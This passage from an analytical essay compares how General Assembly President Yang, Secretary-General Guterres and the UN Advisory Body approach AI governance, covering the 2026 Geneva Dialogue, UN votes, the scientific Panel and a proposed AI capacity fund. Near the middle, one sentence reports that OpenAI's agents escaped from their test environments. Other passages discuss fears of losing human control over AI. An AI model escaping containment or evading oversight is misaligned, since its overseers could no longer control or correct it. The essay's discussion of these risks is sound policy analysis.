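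Governments' role in nominating experts caused trouble immediately. Ukraine said it abstained because of Russia's nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom supported the Panel but urged its members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreements.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. By that count, 30 of the UN's 193 member states were absent, although Guterres told the meeting that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together, and Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 sat at the table. Still, 163 is more than twice the 75 countries that had joined any of the Advisory Body's seven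 initiatives.

The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It apparently accepted discussion of AI at the UN but opposed governing it there.

The meeting produced no rules, and its organisers had not promised any. The Estonian co-chair said at the opening that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The co-chairs' summary, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging agreement:

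- AI can help development, if countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs called the UN "a distinctive convening platform". This is a more modest version of Yang's claim, which included the word "only".

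Including more governments also changes the priorities. In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. Yang shared the governments' priorities. The Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make any policy recommendations, including on this question, because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

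Experts at a Brookings forum on 23 July were divided over the results. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. One suggested that the UN could most plausibly serve as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions. Some governments already treat the UN as one forum among several. Costa Rica, which co-led the 2025 negotiation, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Geneva meeting, both joined Pax Silica in June.

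### The autumn 2026 session

In the Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, compared with five in the debate four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Khalilur Rahman, then President of the Assembly, said that AI governance must be inclusive and "prevent a new divide", much as Yang had.

The most consequential discussions took place elsewhere. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the United States and China also made a narrow deal on AI incidents. The two countries, which together have about 90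 percent of the computing power that the Panel counted, did not need the other 191 UN members to reach it.

The broad majority of February did not hold in late November, when an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

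The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, a role most of the draft's opponents accept. Norway and Switzerland voted against it, although both had joined a statement welcoming the Panel in February. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The European Union complained that Russia was trying to influence the coming review of the Compact before the real discussions had begun. These governments were defending the arrangement Yang's co-facilitators had negotiated, so their votes are weak evidence against the UN as a forum, though they do show how easily a disagreement about process can split a body that includes everyone.

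Zambia abstained for a reason much closer to Yang's concerns. It said nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, due to meet in New York in May 2027.

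## How Yang's view compares with those of Guterres and the Advisory Body

Zambia was asking who would pay. Yang left that question mostly open, while Guterres spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to answer it. Yang, Guterres and the Advisory Body agreed that AI can speed up development, that some countries benefit from it more than others and that all countries should help govern it. They differed on what to fear most, what poorer countries need, who should pay for it and how much the UN should do itself.

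Some of these differences come from their roles. Yang chaired the Assembly for one year and had promised its members impartiality. Guterres has led the Secretariat for almost ten years, and governments ask him for detailed proposals. The Advisory Body's members served in a personal capacity and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Yang's speeches were short, so an omission from them is weaker evidence of his views than the same omission from the report would be of the members' views.

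### The Advisory Body's argument and recommendations

Guterres proposed the Advisory Body in 2020 and set it up in October 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* (September 2024), he described it as a geographically diverse, gender-balanced group from governments, companies, civil society and universities. Its members consulted more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on particular subjects. Their final report was a majority consensus, so no member had to endorse every point.

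The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that AI crosses borders at every stage. The minerals and training data used to build it come from many countries, companies deploy the same general-purpose systems around the world, and a decision in one country can cause harm in another. National rules are therefore necessary but not enough. The members concluded that existing international efforts left out much of the world, did not fit together and often led to little action. They wanted global rules partly to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights.

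This reasoning supports international rules better than universal ones. If a few countries have most of the computing power for advanced AI, an agreement among those few could prevent much of the race. The Advisory Body answered that the technology will spread, so no group of states will be able to control it for long. It also argued from fairness that people should have a meaningful role in decisions about technology that affects them. This second argument is closer to Yang's and does not depend on how fast AI spreads.

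The Advisory Body made seven recommendations in its final report. Governments adopted the Compact that same week, and they treated the seven recommendations very differently from one another.

| Recommendation | In the Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | A commitment to create one, with no mention of the proposed quarterly digests | Taken up |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | A commitment to start one, with no set frequency and no mention of sharing AI incidents | Taken up |
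| AI standards exchange | A call for standards organisations to collaborate | Weakened |
| Network of centres offering training, computing power and data | Encouragement of partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms | Weakened |
| Global fund for AI | A request to Guterres for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
| Global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Weakened |
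| AI office in the Secretariat | A request for a proposal for an office on digital cooperation as a whole | Broadened |

Governments kept all seven subjects in some form, but made firm commitments only on evidence and discussion. They were more cautious about every proposal that needed large sums of money or shared computing power. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), credits the Advisory Body with the idea for the Panel and the Dialogue. The Advisory Body must have had most of that influence before its final report, since governments had been working on the Pact and its annexes for two years. They evidently knew about the proposed fund, because they mentioned it in the Compact.

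### Guterres's programme in 2025

Guterres said in September 2024 that he fully supported all seven recommendations. When the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue a year later, his spokesman called the decision a "pathbreaking milestone", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*.

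On 25 September 2025, Guterres, in his speech launching the Global Dialogue, described a system with three pillars:

- **Policy.** The Dialogue would promote safe AI systems that respect human rights, make national rules more compatible and encourage open-source tools.
- **Science.** The Panel would be an "early-warning system and evidence engine", giving every government access to the same independent assessments.
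- **Capacity.** Rich and poor countries would narrow the gap in computing power, data, research, training and safety standards, partly through a new fund.

Yang had welcomed the institutions in the first two pillars. On the third, Guterres went well beyond him.

### Which danger comes first

The danger Yang stressed most was that people and countries would be excluded from the benefits of AI. His second concern was misuse by criminals and people who spread false information. He came close to raising loss of human control only in his acceptance speech of June 2024.

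Guterres also worried about exclusion, but he was already discussing control and concentrated power. In 2024 he said that AI "must always be under human control" (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In his September 2024 message on the Advisory Body's report, he mentioned serious concerns that a small group of countries and companies held the power of AI. That December, three months into Yang's term, he told the Security Council that AI was outpacing humanity's ability to govern it. He wanted international guardrails and warned that delay could increase the risks to peace (UN Geneva, 2024).

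The contrast is partly due to the setting, since the Security Council deals with threats to peace, while Yang gave his main AI speeches at meetings on development. Guterres's speech of 25 September 2025 is a fairer comparison, because he gave it at a UN meeting on civilian AI governance soon after Yang left office. Guterres was nearly as optimistic there as Yang had been. He asked whether people would govern AI's transformation of the world or "let it govern us", but did not describe any particular catastrophe.

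The Advisory Body listed many dangers, including bias, surveillance, disinformation, false answers from language models, energy use, autonomous weapons and the concentration of wealth and power, but declined to choose a main one. It also warned of "missed uses", benefits that people never receive because they lack trust, skills or good governance, which is close to Yang's main concern. Some of the people it consulted feared human extinction. The members wrote that they did not know whether utopia or dystopia was more likely, and concentrated on the near term. But they said that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully.

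In 2026 Guterres became much more alarmed. In February he told a summit in New Delhi that AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* records his warnings at the Geneva Dialogue in July about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth. He said that institutions built for machines that follow commands were not ready for "machines that decide".

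*UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that on 16 September Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Six days later, in his last address to the Assembly's general debate, he said that power increasingly depended on data, computing capacity and algorithms, and was "highly-concentrated" (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*).

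Guterres had therefore added loss of control to his worries about inequality. The gap between him and Yang looks widest in these later statements, but Yang had left office a year earlier. When he left, OpenAI's agents had not yet escaped from their test environments, and fewer AI developers were calling for a pause. Yang might have become more alarmed too. But Guterres was already raising the issue of human control during Yang's term, so the events of 2026 do not explain the whole difference.

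### Autonomous weapons

Guterres has been firmest about weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 24 September 2025 he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", according to Lokmat Times' *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025). In Geneva the following July he called such weapons "killer robots" and said that international law must ban them. He objected to machines deciding to kill, not to all military uses of AI.

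He made that demand at a meeting whose mandate covers only civilian AI. He argued that "the same models and chips" had already reached the battlefield. This is a good argument against treating civilian and military AI as separate technologies, but it doesn't show that the same UN body should deal with both. Governments would probably have found it harder to agree on the Panel and the Dialogue if these had covered weapons.

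Yang worked within the civilian limit. Despite his interest in small arms and the laws of war, he did not include autonomous weapons among the AI risks he named in 2025. The Advisory Body took a middle position. It said that these weapons raised serious legal, security and humanitarian questions, but wanted its proposed AI office to concentrate on civilian uses.

### What capacity means

For Yang, capacity mostly meant internet access, digital skills and shared public systems. He gave one sentence to sharing resources and infrastructure for AI. Guterres gave a much fuller definition in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the Assembly dated 2 July that governments had requested in the Compact.

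He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries with weak infrastructure and very few experts to "AI developers" that build their own large models. The lowest tier needs what he called a "minimum irreducible" capacity of some skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national AI strategy and cooperation with other countries. A country with this minimum could test AI in its public services, adapt existing models and take a meaningful part in negotiations about AI rules. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states had no national AI strategy, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

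The Advisory Body had taken a similar view, but with more emphasis on limits. It said that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, though it called this a proxy because most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI requires. It thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries computing power that even the richest struggle to get. It aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", which would leave the leading countries far ahead. It also said that not every society needs large numbers of computer scientists to build its own models.

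Yang's definition was narrower, but it still fits the countries in the lowest tier, which Guterres described as having unreliable connectivity and unstable energy. Guterres also included stable internet access in the basic infrastructure that every country needs. Unlike Yang, he said that digital public infrastructure can help a country build large, high-quality national datasets. The vaccination registers and payment systems that Yang praised in April 2025 therefore have a direct use in AI development, provided that governments protect people's privacy.

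The evidence for cheap training programmes is weaker. Guterres cited a German course for officials as an example of support that does not require large grants, saying that more than 87 percent of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Individual officials do not adopt national strategies, so the figure might count graduates who worked on a strategy, or graduates from countries that adopted one. Either way, it does not show that the course caused the change.

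### Who pays, and how much

Yang wanted reform of the international financial system and spoke of an adapted Marshall Plan. The Advisory Body recommended a global fund with public and private contributions, including donated computing power and data. Only Guterres proposed an amount. In his July 2025 report, he suggested an initial $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from the lowest tier to the next in two to four years.

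Voluntary contributions from governments and philanthropic foundations would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested several less usual sources:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions.
- Donor governments could make long-term pledges, which a fund would turn into cash by selling bonds.
- Creditors could cancel debts if the borrowing countries spent equivalent sums on AI capacity.
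- Development banks could lend money alongside the fund's grants.

The debt proposal is closest to Yang's concerns, because it would help governments that cannot afford to borrow more. But it would tie the relief to AI, and an indebted government may have better uses for the money.

To raise $1 billion, platforms would have to donate on $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $10 trillion at the lower one. Guterres compared the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. At that pace, roughly $130 million a year, a similar scheme would take more than 20 years to raise $3 billion. The ticket charge was also compulsory for passengers, whereas the platform donations would be voluntary.

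Even the full $3 billion would be modest. The UN counts 92 countries as particularly vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If the fund reached all of them, each would get about $33 million. This could pay for training, datasets and a small shared computing centre, but would fall far short of paying for the most advanced AI. Guterres defended the fund as a way to help countries get started and attract further investment, which is a more realistic aim than closing the divide.

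In New Delhi in February 2026, he set the fund's target at the top of his range, 3 billion US dollars, which he said was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue (United Nations). In Geneva five months later, he put the previous year's private investment in AI infrastructure at nearly half a trillion dollars. The fund's target is about 0.6 percent of that.

By then the fund still did not exist, almost two years after the Advisory Body recommended it. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he would "shortly" submit his recommendations on the fund to the Assembly. The UN's tracker for the Compact nevertheless marks the milestone on AI financing as completed, because governments asked only for a report on the options (United Nations' *Objective 5.9*).

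Large announcements elsewhere are not a reliable substitute. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, twenty times Guterres's target. In his July 2025 report, Guterres noted that several such announcements had no identified source of funding. He also warned that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent announcements.

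Yang could have supported the UN fund in his speech on Africa's digital future, which came 19 days after the date on Guterres's report, but he did not mention the fund. He may have wanted to avoid taking sides on a proposal before the Assembly, though he did support reform of the international financial system.

### Coordination or powers of its own

While Yang was in office, he, Guterres and the Advisory Body held similar views on how the UN should relate to other AI governance efforts. The Advisory Body described the UN as an "enabling connector" between existing efforts. Yang's office also expected those efforts to continue, although his claim that inclusive governance is possible "only at the United Nations" sounds stronger than the Advisory Body's description. Guterres said in September 2025 that the Dialogue would complement the work of the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations, and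 provide "an inclusive, stable home" for coordination.

The Advisory Body proposed a light network as the best option for the time being, because its members knew how hard it is to build large international institutions. They added that if the risks became more acute, the world might need bodies that monitor AI development, verify what companies and governments say, enforce rules and respond to emergencies.

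While Yang was in office, the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Presidents, commissioned a 2025 expert report on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. The experts proposed stronger options, asking the Assembly to hold a special session on the subject and to consider a global observatory, a certification system for safe AI, a framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency. They were mainly concerned that people could lose control of such AI.

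Guterres moved in the same direction in 2026. In Geneva he asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" from the most advanced systems. In September he said that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem. He then proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Such oversight would go beyond coordination, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has the power to carry it out.

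Verification is the hard part of the proposal, because an inspector would need access to companies' models and computing centres, most of which are in the United States and China. President Trump told the same session that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested that every region develop its own computing power and models and keep the ability to audit the systems it uses. That would avoid the need for a global inspector, but it would leave out countries that cannot afford auditors unless someone else paid.

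Guterres steps down at the end of 2026. Major powers increasingly bypassed the UN over the preceding decade, according to CNA's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for independent oversight.
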